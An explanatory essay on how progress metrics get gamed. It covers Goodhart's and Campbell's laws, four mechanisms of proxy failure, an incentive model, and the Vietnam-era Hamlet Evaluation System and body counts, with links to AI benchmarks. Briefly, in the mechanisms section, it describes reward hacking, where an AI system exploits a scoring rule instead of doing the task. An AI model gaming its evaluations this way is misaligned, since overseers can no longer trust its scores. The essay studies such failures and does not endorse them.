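# How official progress metrics get gamed, and what this means for evaluating AI systems

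## What a progress metric is, and why rewarding it can spoil it

A progress metric is a number that an organization reports at intervals to show whether things are getting better. Governments publish unemployment rates, exam results and hospital waiting times. Companies publish sales and customer counts, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People rely on these numbers because the results they care about, such as healthy patients or working software, are slow or expensive to observe directly. But once someone's pay, budget or reputation depends on a number, that person has a reason to raise or lower it in the easiest way available, which may not improve the result it is meant to track. Social scientists were already describing this problem in the 1950s, and it is now best known as Goodhart's law, after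 a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. AI researchers have adopted much of the social scientists' vocabulary because training and comparing AI models consists largely of raising scores.

### The main terms, in one example

Suppose a firm wants healthier staff. Health is the outcome, the result the firm wants. Because health is hard to measure directly, the firm hands out step counters and uses steps walked as a proxy, something easier to measure that stands for the outcome. When the firm starts publishing the average step count every month, the proxy becomes a progress metric. If the firm then pays a bonus to everyone who reaches 10,000 steps a day, 10,000 is a target, a value of the metric that people gain by reaching or lose by missing. An employee who clips the counter to a dog's collar is gaming the metric, which means improving it in a way that does not improve the outcome.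 This is gaming even if the firm has no rule against it.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it captures. A step counter that shows 6,000 steps on the left wrist and 9,000 on the right is unreliable. The counter on the dog is highly reliable, because a second one on the same collar would show nearly the same figure every day, but it is not a valid measure of the owner's exercise. Measuring again with better instruments will therefore expose an unreliable metric but may completely miss a gamed one.

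A proxy can correlate with an outcome without being a valid measure of it. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, a paper on designing measures that resist abuse, Manheim (2018) follows earlier work on measurement theory in holding that validity requires a causal relationship. For example, people who walk a lot may be healthier on average partly because ill people walk less. To the extent that this is true, paying people to walk more will improve their health less than the correlation suggests.

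### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. *Goodhart's law* (2018), by the British economist Charles Goodhart, recounts that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets.

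Goodhart closely watched the British authorities try a new approach, which they adopted in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of his paper from the time, describes their "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience with it. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and never expected anyone to use it seriously.

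The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion a little earlier, while working on how to evaluate social programs. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011) grew out of a talk he gave in Hungary in May 1974. It contains what he called "pessimistic laws", which hold that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the activity it was supposed to track.

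Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, people trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and almost none protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until recently nobody had used the local census figures for political decisions. He also cited Soviet factories with production targets. A nail factory made the largest nails it could if planners set its target by weight, and the smallest if they set it by number of items. In an American employment office, staff who were rated by the number of cases they handled conducted quick and useless interviews. When they were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who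 most needed help, a practice known as creaming.

Goodhart's remark concerns inference. A relation that held while nobody was using it as a means of control may fail once somebody does, even without cheating. This is close to what economists call the Lucas critique, the argument that policymakers cannot count on past patterns, because people change their behavior when the policy governing them changes. Campbell was concerned with people under pressure, and he made the stronger claim that both the work and the indicator's description of it get worse. The Soviet planner ends up with misleading production figures and a shortage of ordinary nails. Campbell's formula leaves out a point Goodhart made later, that the authorities who set a target often want to be able to claim success and may therefore tolerate manipulation they can plainly see.

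The best-known wording came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she wrote about the spread of audit through British universities and argued that audit endangers the life of the institution it monitors. *Goodhart's law* quotes her version as a restatement of the same idea: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less the grade helps to tell them apart, which can happen even if every student has earned it honestly.

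Strathern's sentence is the most memorable of the three but the least careful, because it drops the hedges in Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more ... the more". Campbell noted that some indicators seemed fairly immune to distortion, including the American cost-of-living index, even though it was constantly used in political decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why. AI papers often quote Strathern's sentence and then argue something milder. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper by sceptics of AI, applies it to benchmarks but claims only that the correlation between score and capability "weakens" when developers optimize for the benchmark. How far the correlation weakens, and whether it can turn negative, depends on the mechanism.

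### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that the slogan combines. They imagine a regulator who has a goal G but cannot observe it, so the regulator selects on a proxy M, for instance by accepting only cases where M exceeds a threshold.

Regressional Goodhart happens because the proxy includes noise, so that M = G + noise. A very high M usually reflects both a high G and some good luck, so top scorers have, on average, a lower G than their scores. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a person's G is, on average, exactly half as far above the mean as their score. Someone who scores 20 points above average is therefore, on average, 10 points above average in G. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives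 the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller people are generally better at basketball, but the tallest are unlikely to be the best.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* treats it as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a noisy score. Both can be right, because the discount corrects the estimate of how good the winner is but does not change which option wins if all the scores are equally noisy. This effect may explain part of Goodhart's monetary puzzle. A central bank that picks the steadiest of several past relationships is partly selecting for luck, which may not continue.

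The harm noise can do depends on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal has, so that rare errors are enormous, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases. Selecting harder on the proxy remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail ("benign"), but as the error's tail grows heavier, selection becomes useless ("weak") and eventually harmful ("strong"). In the firm with the step counters, ordinary miscounts of a few hundred steps will barely change the staff ranking, but a rare fault that adds a million steps will put people with faulty counters at the top, regardless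 of how much they walk.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has checked its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design range, so the relation between the reading and the damage changes in the storms that matter most. Sometimes the relation was always curved but looked straight over the observed range. In other cases, different causes take over beyond some boundary. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and can't be seen coming from ordinary cases.

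In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a correlation without acting on its cause. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades, but, as Manheim observes, a teacher who moves the weakest students to the front row will probably see that pattern vanish. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. If long answers tend to be good because informative answers run long, a system that selects for length will get longer answers but not better ones. This can happen even when the person acting understands the situation correctly. An engineer with a perfect map of wind speeds who builds many windmills in the windiest valley will slow the wind there and make the map wrong.

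Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. The usual example is a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a supposed one, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and local people bred cobras to collect it. The second party can also use the other three mechanisms. Campbell passed on rumors that some remedial-education programs took only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those children had just had a bad day and would have improved on the second test without any teaching, so the programs reported a regressional effect as a gain. The closest equivalent in AI is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the proxy and not to any intent on the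 system's part.

These mechanisms often occur together, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Averaging over more measurements reduces noise, but it won't show a teacher whether front-row seats cause good grades. To find that out, the teacher has to move some students and see whether their grades change. Neither step would have stopped people from breeding cobras for the bounty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimization does not always lower performance on the real goal. It calls for testing a proxy under the same pressure it will face later.

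### Fraud, legal gaming, honest optimism and a bad proxy

An overseer who understands the statistical mechanism still may not know what to do about the people involved. When a metric improves and the outcome does not, somebody may have lied, exploited the rules, or sincerely believed the good news, or the metric may never have been fit for the purpose. All four explanations could apply to one of Campbell's cases, for which he relied on a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick. Police departments in some American jurisdictions were held accountable for their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved, and came under heavy pressure when it was low.

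Some officers did not record citizens' complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. This is fraud or close to it, because the officers know the records are false. The usual remedies are inspection and punishment, but Campbell noted that these evasions were hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed.

Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries. Each confession improved the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes. Plea bargaining was tolerated, so much of this gaming was within the rules. An inspector looking for forged entries would not have caught it, because the burglars had actually signed the confessions. To prevent this kind of gaming, the overseer has to change the rule, for example by counting a confession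 as a solved crime only if other evidence supports it, or make the clearance rate matter less. Manheim lists other options, including keeping the metric secret, randomly varying how much each component counts, and choosing the metric only after people have acted. But secrecy makes a system look unfair, and choosing the metric afterwards leaves room for favoritism.

A detective who believes every one of those confessions reports in good faith, and the threat of punishment will not make his reports more accurate, because he does not think he is doing anything wrong. Such honest optimism is likely wherever people grade work they are responsible for, as American advisers did when they rated the security of hamlets in the Vietnam War. Campbell described a related "overadvocacy trap". Overcoming institutional inertia takes so much effort that supporters of a new program promise far too much, and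 then even a good program disappoints and its managers come to fear evaluation. He recommended that advocates argue from the seriousness of the problem instead of the certainty of their solution, and that they plan from the start for a second attempt. Two critics, Shaver and Staines, replied that if an administrator has only tentative faith in a program, everyone else will make only a half-hearted effort. Campbell conceded that the trap remained. A more dependable remedy is to have the work graded by someone who is not responsible for it.

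Finally, the clearance rate would be a questionable proxy for public safety even if every officer were honest and no burglar bargained. It measures the share of crimes that police solve, so a force that prevents many easily solved thefts may see its rate fall because the remaining crimes are harder to solve. Auditing the entries wouldn't fix this, because an accurate clearance rate would still measure the wrong thing. A better proxy would help, and sometimes a clearer goal. Manheim points out that members of a committee may want incompatible things, in which case no single metric can serve them all. In the firm with the step counters, the finance director may take "healthier staff" to mean fewer sick days, while the company doctor takes it to mean lower blood pressure.

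### A worked case: paying for a score that people can game

Economists usually analyze this incentive problem with a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In it, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Strong rewards for what the employer can measure pull effort away from what the employer can't, so the best contract may offer only weak rewards for measured performance, or none.

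Take a clerk in Campbell's employment office who earns a bonus for each case closed. Let *a* be the amount of real work, cases that the clerk handles properly, and let *g* be the amount of gaming, cases that the clerk hurries through to get them off the list. The score cannot tell them apart:

M = a + g

Each further unit of either activity takes the clerk more effort than the last, so the total effort is a²/2 + c·g²/2, where *c* measures how hard gaming is. It is low if nobody reads the files and high if a supervisor telephones clients afterwards. The bonus is *b* per point of score. The outcome the office wants is a − h·g, where *h* is the harm done by each hurried case, for example because the client takes an unsuitable job and is back a month later.

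The clerk chooses *a* and *g* to maximize the bonus minus the cost of effort, b(a + g) − a²/2 − c·g²/2. One more unit of real work raises the bonus by b and the cost of effort by a, so the clerk stops at a = b. One more unit of gaming raises the bonus by b and the cost of effort by c·g, so the clerk stops at g = b/c. These choices give a score of b(1 + 1/c) and an outcome of b(1 − h/c). With the harm fixed at h = 0.5, three offices compare as follows.

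| Office | Bonus b | Difficulty of gaming c | Real work a | Gaming g | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax checks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Strict checks | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Strict checks, higher bonus | 2.4 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.1 |

The lax office scores 3, while the office with strict checks and the same bonus scores 1.25. Yet the lax office does no net good, because the harm from its hurried cases cancels the good from its proper ones. A ministry that ranked the two offices by score would reward the wrong one. If the lax office adopted strict checks, its score would drop to 1.25 while its service improved, and anyone who watched only the score would conclude that the reform had failed.

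The office in the last row also scores 3, and it does the most good of all, so a low score is not necessarily a good sign. Where gaming is hard, a bigger bonus raises both the score and the outcome, and the score is then a fair guide. But a score of 3 is compatible with an outcome of 0 and with an outcome of 2.1, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Somebody has to learn about *c* and *h* by reading files and calling clients.

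The same algebra shows when incentives should be weak. If gaming is so easy that c is smaller than h, the outcome b(1 − h/c) is negative, and every increase in the bonus makes it worse. Suppose also that the office must compensate the clerk for all effort, including wasted effort. The bonus that leaves the largest outcome after subtracting that compensation is b = (c − h)/(c + 1), provided that c is larger than h. With strict checks, this bonus is 0.7. With lax checks, it is zero, and the office does best to pay a flat salary and use the case count only as a statistic. An employer who wants strong incentives therefore has to pay for strict checks first.

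The case leaves a good deal out. It involves no luck, so it omits the regressional effect and workers' dislike of risky income, both of which would be further reasons for caution about the bonus. It covers only adversarial failure, not the employer's own mistakes about cause and effect. Gaming also takes no time away from real work, so the clerk does one unit of real work at a bonus of 1 however easy gaming is. The case understates the damage here, because a real clerk with an eight-hour day would hurry some clients who might otherwise have got proper attention. But it also overstates the damage by leaving out conscience, since many clerks would refuse to hurry a client however large the bonus. Finally, the bonus rises smoothly with the score, while many real targets are thresholds, which put most of the pressure on people just below the line.

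Perhaps the most important omission is time. The difficulty of gaming, *c*, is fixed here, but in a real office staff learn tricks and teach them to each other, so *c* tends to fall unless somebody keeps repairing the rules. If the bonus stays the same while *c* falls, the score rises each year while the outcome gets worse. Staff may also get better at their jobs, which would raise both the score and the outcome. A chart of the scores would look much the same in either case.

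## Rating one's own results: the hamlet scores of the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, the United States and the South Vietnamese government tried to bring the countryside under the government's control and win the support of the people who lived there. This work, called pacification, combined armed protection against the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, with schools, clinics, elections and farm programs. Its goal was a safe and loyal rural population, which is hard to observe, and the army's best-known statistic, the count of enemy dead, was a poor measure of it. In January 1967, American officials therefore began using a progress metric designed for pacification, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). Each month, American military advisers graded the hamlets (small settlements that were grouped into villages) in their districts, so they were grading a program they were also helping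 to carry out.

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, President Johnson told officials that he wanted dates and numbers, and asked whether they had any "coonskins on the wall" (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972, *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam*). At the time, officials had maps on which advisers colored each area according to who controlled it. One American in Quang Nam province described how the South Vietnamese army would station a regiment in a district for a few weeks. Attacks fell while the troops were there, so the map showed an improvement, and attacks soared again once the regiment moved on. The map reflected where the regiment was rather than whether the district was safe, even though nobody had lied.

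In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, asked the CIA for a better system and wanted it running by January. A team from Washington proposed that each adviser answer 191 yes-or-no questions about every hamlet. The average district had about 50 hamlets, and American officials in Saigon thought so many questions would be an impossible burden, so the designers settled on 18 multiple-choice questions. They designed and programmed the system in two weeks, according to *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher's history of its computing.

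### From one worksheet to the national figure

The worksheet had 18 items, nine on security and nine on development, which covered government, health, education, welfare and the local economy. For each item the adviser picked one of five short descriptions, from E (worst) to A (best). On the item for military incidents, A meant there had been none in or near the hamlet that month. C meant long-range fire at night, Viet Cong activity in neighboring hamlets and occasional sniping on the roads. E meant armed Viet Cong units in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day. The adviser also answered 14 questions about particular problems, such as misconduct by friendly troops. If the Viet Cong controlled a hamlet, he marked it VC and did not grade it.

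The adviser had little time for this. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), an evaluation that the army commissioned from a research company called Simulmatics, found that advisers spent an average of 12.3 hours a month filling in the forms, or about 15 minutes per hamlet in a district with 50 hamlets. One adviser took 45 minutes for his whole district. Belcher describes the advisers as visiting every hamlet every month, but only 16 of the 39 advisers who answered the study's question about visits said they visited at least 80% of their hamlets, and 13 said they visited fewer than 60%. More than half of the advisers had no training in Vietnamese. For the rest of their information, advisers depended heavily on local officials, especially the South Vietnamese district chief.

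The worksheets then went to the province, where a more senior adviser gave them a fairly light check. Just over half of the province advisers had ever disagreed with a rating, mostly over procedure. Disagreements over substance were usually about population figures. In Saigon, clerks punched each hamlet's information onto a card, about 11,000 a month, and a machine calculated an overall grade. It counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, and averaged the 18 items without weighting them. An average between 2.5 and 3.5 became a C, and one between 3.5 and 4.5 became a B. Officials could then add up the populations of hamlets with a given grade to get a national figure. They counted C hamlets, along with the As and Bs, as "relatively secure".

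Suppose an adviser gives a hamlet of 1,500 people a D on all nine security items and a B on all nine development items. Its average is

(9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3.0

so it gets a C, and 1,500 people join the relatively secure population. Yet a D for military incidents meant frequent sniping on the roads and Viet Cong activity in the hamlet at night. The clinic and the school have made up for the snipers. Cooper and colleagues list this masking among the criticisms of HES, along with the complaint that many C hamlets were not secure at all. The problem does not depend on anybody exaggerating. Every one of the 18 grades could be right and the national figure would still mislead anyone who took "secure" to mean safe.

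### Checking the advisers against the villagers

Pool and colleagues wanted to know whether other observers would have given the same grades. Their fieldwork began in August 1967, when HES was seven months old. American analysts interviewed advisers in 40 districts, who were promised anonymity. In 28 of those districts, teams of Saigon University students separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The students asked residents, for example, whether it was safe to go to the market in the evening and whether they sent their children to school. It was too dangerous for the students to work in hamlets rated E or VC.

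The analysts turned the interview answers into HES grades, first from the residents' answers and then from the hamlet chiefs'. They also gave each hamlet a grade of their own, within the range of the other two. The table shows how each of these three sets of grades correlates with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.

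| Compared with | All items | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | .07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. For security this is about 28%, which is respectable for a hurried judgment about a dangerous place. For the residents it is 0.5%, so an adviser's grade for a hamlet told you almost nothing about the grade its residents' answers would produce.

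Pool and colleagues correctly pointed out that the comparison ratings were also rough estimates, and that errors in either set of ratings reduce the correlation between them. But correcting for such errors raises high correlations by more than low ones. If half of the variation in the comparison ratings was noise, the advisers' correlation with a noise-free version would be the observed correlation divided by the square root of 0.5. The correlation for security would rise from .53 to .75, but the one for residents would rise only from .07 to .10.

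The absence of the worst hamlets probably also lowered the correlations. Telling a peaceful hamlet from one the Viet Cong occupy every night is easier than telling a B from a C, and a sample with both extremes would have let the advisers show that they could do it. The absence also means that the study did not test the ratings of the most dangerous hamlets, where a grade that was too high could have led to deaths.

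The agreement between the advisers and the chiefs may overstate how accurate the advisers were. Eighteen of the 40 advisers named village and hamlet chiefs as a source for their ratings, and 30 named the district chief. If a hamlet chief told the adviser in July that the hamlet was quiet and told a student the same in August, the two ratings would agree whether or not it was true. The analysts drew on the same interviews with the chiefs for their ratings, so the two correlations of .53 are not independent confirmations. Only the residents came close to being an outside check, and the advisers' ratings agreed least with theirs.

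### How much agreement chance would produce

Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was "basically sound" as a reporting device for the country as a whole and down to the district level. Their first reason was that the adviser's overall grade was within one letter of the comparison rating in a substantial number of hamlets. In the comparison with the residents, this was true of 68.9% of the hamlets. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two people who knew nothing about the hamlets would also often agree to within one letter.

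The real advisers rated one of the 106 hamlets in the sample A and the rest B, C or D. An adviser who never left his office and gave every hamlet a C would have agreed with them to within one letter in 105 cases, even though his ratings contained no information about any hamlet.

The study discusses this problem with the example of two people calling heads or tails, who will agree about half the time. It then calculates how much agreement to expect by chance, using the proportion of hamlets that each kind of rater put at each level. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, as they would be if the advisers' grades were shuffled among the hamlets at random, they would still match 66.8% of the time.

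So the advisers did 2.1 percentage points better than shuffled grades. A perfect set of ratings would have done 33.2 points better. The usual correction for chance, which statisticians call kappa, divides the first number by the second:

(68.9 − 66.8) / (100 − 66.8) = 2.1 / 33.2 ≈ 0.06

The advisers' and residents' ratings were within one letter grade of each other in 73 of the 106 hamlets. Randomly shuffling the ratings would have produced about 71 such matches. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they scored about 6%.

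An annex to the study gives exactly the same percentages for the comparison with the analysts, so one of the two labels may be wrong. A result so close to chance does fit the residents' correlation of .07 better than the analysts' .23. Kappa can also be low for competent raters when nearly all the cases are alike, because chance agreement is then high and leaves them little room to do better. That may have happened to some extent here, since more than four-fifths of the sampled hamlets were rated B or C. Even then, the 68.9% is no evidence that the advisers could tell the hamlets apart.

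The verdict of "basically sound" therefore rests on the wrong number. The security ratings, the only ones that were statistically significant individually, were better evidence, but they support a narrower conclusion, which the authors also drew, that HES was "a reasonably reliable method of estimating security trends". The authors also warned that some of the individual items were too unreliable for judging a particular hamlet. But a reader who saw only "basically sound" would have had no reason to suspect that the headline agreement was close to what chance would produce.

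Averaging hamlet grades across a district cancels errors that go in different directions, so the district's average should be more accurate than any one hamlet's grade. The advisers' district averages were within one letter of the analysts' in 20 of 28 districts. But averages bunch together more than single grades do, so chance agreement was probably at least as high as it was for single hamlets. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the advisers share.

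### Where the optimism came from

The advisers did share a bias toward optimism. In seven of the 28 districts, their average rating was more than a letter grade above the analysts', and in only one was it more than a letter below. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 7% of the time, so the district averages alone are weak evidence. But among the individual hamlets, the advisers were too optimistic by more than a letter in 31 cases and too pessimistic by that much in two.

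Advisers had reasons to inflate their ratings, and Pool and colleagues looked for signs that they did. The province advisers, who wrote the district advisers' performance reviews, all said that a rise or fall in the HES scores did not count in those reviews. Only one district adviser said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two of the 40 said that the district chief had pressed them to change a rating, and both said the pressure had failed. Pool and colleagues also checked how the ratings changed over time and did not find the steady rise over a tour of duty that one might expect from an adviser building a record of success.

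This evidence has some value, but part of it is officers telling an army-sponsored study that they and their colleagues were honest. The record of rating changes is harder to fake, but it has a gap, which the study acknowledges. Advisers made fewer changes over time, which might mean that the system was settling down or that they were not reporting it when hamlets got worse. An adviser who left a worsening hamlet's rating unchanged would not create a suspicious rise in the record.

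The pattern of errors suggests that advisers did not deliberately inflate their ratings. They were more optimistic than other observers about development, but no more optimistic about security, and perhaps slightly less. An officer trying to impress his superiors would have been unlikely to leave out security, which they cared about most. Development was also where the descriptions were vaguest and soldiers had the least training, so honest optimism was most likely to affect those ratings. Advisers who spoke some Vietnamese agreed with the analysts in 14 of 16 districts, compared with six of 12 for those who did not. The ratings agreed in all nine districts with a civilian adviser, and in 11 of the 19 without one. These differences may be partly luck because there were so few districts, and the study couldn't separate one influence from another, but they suggest that some of the optimism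 came from not knowing enough.

The authors also took seriously the possibility that the advisers were right. Advisers who used the widest range of sources were, if anything, more often optimistic than the rest. An adviser who had read the plans for a new clinic might know something that a farmer did not. The authors could not decide between these explanations from the ratings alone, so they recommended five or six detailed studies of individual hamlets and the advisers who rated them.

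If every adviser rates every hamlet half a letter too high, the month-to-month changes are still right even though the levels are wrong. Pool and colleagues argued on these grounds that the advisers' optimism did not cast doubt on the trends. This is true only if the bias stays constant. One of the 11 advisers who had been in their districts for three months or less was more than a letter too optimistic, compared with six of the 17 who had been there longer. The numbers are again too small to be sure, but if advisers grow more hopeful the longer they stay, a district can appear to improve over a tour when nothing has changed, and then appear to decline when a new adviser arrives.

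The authors proposed a simple remedy for part of this: an adviser should mark a changed grade with an asterisk if he changed it only because his view of the hamlet had changed. Half of the advisers had altered their predecessor's ratings in their first month, and another burst of changes followed a revision of the form in mid-1967. Without the asterisk, both would look like changes in the hamlets themselves.

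### What happened when the scores began to matter

Campbell's law is about indicators that people use to make decisions, and in the summer of 1967 people hardly used HES that way. Three of the four regional commands made little use of it in managing their programs, and some officers there said they didn't trust the ratings or that no computer could give them the information they needed. The study therefore tested HES under conditions that favored honest ratings, and its finding about careers may not hold for later years.

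Pool and colleagues warned of this danger. Headquarters had given the provinces no clear rules for judging a district adviser's performance, and the increasingly prominent HES scores might be used instead. They wanted instructions to reward advisers for candor and accuracy instead of progress. They also recommended that no adviser should have to justify a changed grade to his superiors, and that commanders should show more interest in the reports without seeming to ask for good news. The last is hard to do, because a general who says he reads the hamlet scores carefully every month also gives his subordinates some idea of what he hopes to see.

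Interest in the scores was already growing. *Re-Emphasis on Pacification*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war, reports that by the summer of 1967 pacification had become a major part of American strategy and was taking a steadily larger share of resources. Officials in Washington wanted evidence that it was working, and HES gave them a number. Belcher, citing the study by Cooper and colleagues, writes that advisers were under pressure to show improvement in their districts and so had an incentive to give overly optimistic reports. This does not necessarily contradict the 1968 findings, because an adviser may feel that his superiors want progress without believing that they will check his hamlet grades for it.

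Robert Komer, who ran the American side of pacification in 1967 and 1968, later defended HES by distinguishing the system from its use. He thought the critics were really objecting to the simplistic use of the total scores to suggest progress, and conceded, "Unfortunately, there is much to this criticism." His distinction is partly fair. Advisers made thousands of separate judgments about snipers, schools and wells, and officials above them reduced these to one percentage and presented it as the state of the war. But the designers had built HES so that it could produce such a national indicator, and its own scoring rules let schools offset snipers.

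### Reliability is not validity

Even perfect agreement among advisers, chiefs and residents would not have shown that the grades measured pacification. At the start of their summary, the authors described their subject as "a question of reliability--not validity". They thought the grades' validity was impossible to prove because nobody had an independent measure of pacification to compare them with.

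The advisers also had doubts about what they were measuring. They complained that the form had no place to record whether people were loyal to the government, though loyalty was much of the point of the program. They were unsure whether to grade the government's activity in a hamlet or the hamlet's condition. A good Catholic school seemed not to count, because the instructions appeared to require a government one. Several advisers thought private business was doing more for their districts than any official program. Some remarked that it would be hard to give many parts of the United States an A for development by the form's standards.

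Confusion could also make the grades too low. The worksheet's item on medical services mentioned only visits by mobile medical teams, although the separate guidelines allowed a higher grade if people could reach a permanent clinic. Some advisers read only the worksheet and gave an E to hamlets a short ride from a good government medical station. They then complained that the system did not suit their district.

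Evidence could still have been used to test the validity of the grades. For example, analysts could have checked whether B hamlets suffered fewer attacks than C hamlets over the following six months, or whether officials could sleep in them safely. Such a test would not have measured loyalty, but it would have compared the grades with something that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Taking the scoring away from the advisers

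Officials began to rework HES in 1968. The new version, HES-70, replaced the old one in January 1970, after the two had run side by side for six months. The overlap let analysts see how much of any change in the scores came from the new method.

Instead of deciding that a hamlet deserved a C, as he had under the old system, an adviser now reported facts, such as whether the Viet Cong had attacked on the ground and whether the defenders had driven them off. A computer in Saigon then calculated the score with a formula he did not know. A glossary introduced in 1971 defined words that advisers had been free to interpret. "Sporadically" now meant one to three times a month, and "regularly" meant more than half the time. The new system also covered whole villages, because the old one had left out the thinly populated land between hamlets.

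The 1968 results give some reason to expect this to help. Advisers, chiefs and analysts had agreed comparatively well about schools and the share of refugees in a hamlet, which Pool and colleagues attributed to people being able to count classrooms and heads. But a factual question is not enough if people interpret it differently. Anyone could see the condition of the main route out of a hamlet, yet the advisers' answers on this item correlated with the chiefs' at only .08. Some advisers in the Mekong Delta, where people travel by canal, had thought the question was only about roads, although the form mentioned canals in parentheses.

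Manheim lists hiding the formula as a defense against gaming, and Cooper and colleagues believed it kept advisers from steering their answers toward the score they wanted. But an adviser could still leave out an attack, since anyone could guess without the formula that attacks lower the score. The facts also still came from the same adviser, working with the same interpreter and district chief. For a time, a small group in Saigon checked those facts by sending its own Vietnamese teams to rate selected districts again.

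The secrecy also meant that an adviser who learned that a hamlet had scored badly could not tell what to fix, because he was not supposed to know which of his answers was responsible. The new system made little use of what a good adviser knew but could not fit into a multiple-choice answer. Cooper and colleagues recommended keeping the factual scores but adding written judgments by well-qualified observers and separate intelligence assessments of what the enemy was planning.

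HES had faults, but South Vietnam had no reliable census, and Belcher notes that the system became the only comprehensive record of how many people lived in the countryside and where the hamlets were. How far the data can be trusted depends on the question. It is reasonable to compare how often two districts reported ground attacks, provided that the advisers in both reported attacks in the same way. The national percentage is much harder to trust, because thousands of grades must be free of a shared bias and the averaging rule must make sense. Cooper and colleagues asked senior officials to use the greatest restraint with totals from which somebody had "summarized out" the vital qualifications, such as the D for security given to the hamlet of 1,500 people in the example above.

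## Changing what is counted: enemy losses, enemy strength and claimed savings

The hamlet scores covered pacification. To judge the fighting, the American command in Saigon, MACV (Military Assistance Command, Vietnam), relied heavily on how many enemy soldiers its forces had killed and how many remained. Both numbers depend on who counts as an enemy soldier. A lieutenant who reports a dead farmer as a guerrilla raises the number killed, and a general who leaves part-time militiamen out of the total lowers the number who remain. A similar problem arose in 2025, when President Trump's new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began posting claimed savings that included money the government might never have spent.

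### Attrition and the crossover point

American leaders never allowed the army to launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. For this reason, as Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, explains, the army staked much of its hope on attrition, which means killing or disabling enemy soldiers faster than the enemy can replace them. The arithmetic is simple:

strength next month = strength this month + new troops − losses

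The crossover point is when the enemy starts losing troops faster than it replaces them. Suppose an army of 240,000 loses 10,000 men a month and finds 8,000 replacements. It has passed the crossover point, but at that rate it would take ten years to disappear. The Americans hoped that the communists would see they could not win and give up long before then.

MACV's main evidence of enemy losses was the body count, the number of enemy dead that soldiers found on the battlefield. To this it added an estimate of the men who would later die of their wounds or never fight again. At first it added 28 for every 100 known dead, and by 1967 it added 35, so its estimate for a thousand bodies rose from 1,280 losses to 1,350. The later rule may have been more accurate, but it raised estimated losses by about 5% for the same body count.

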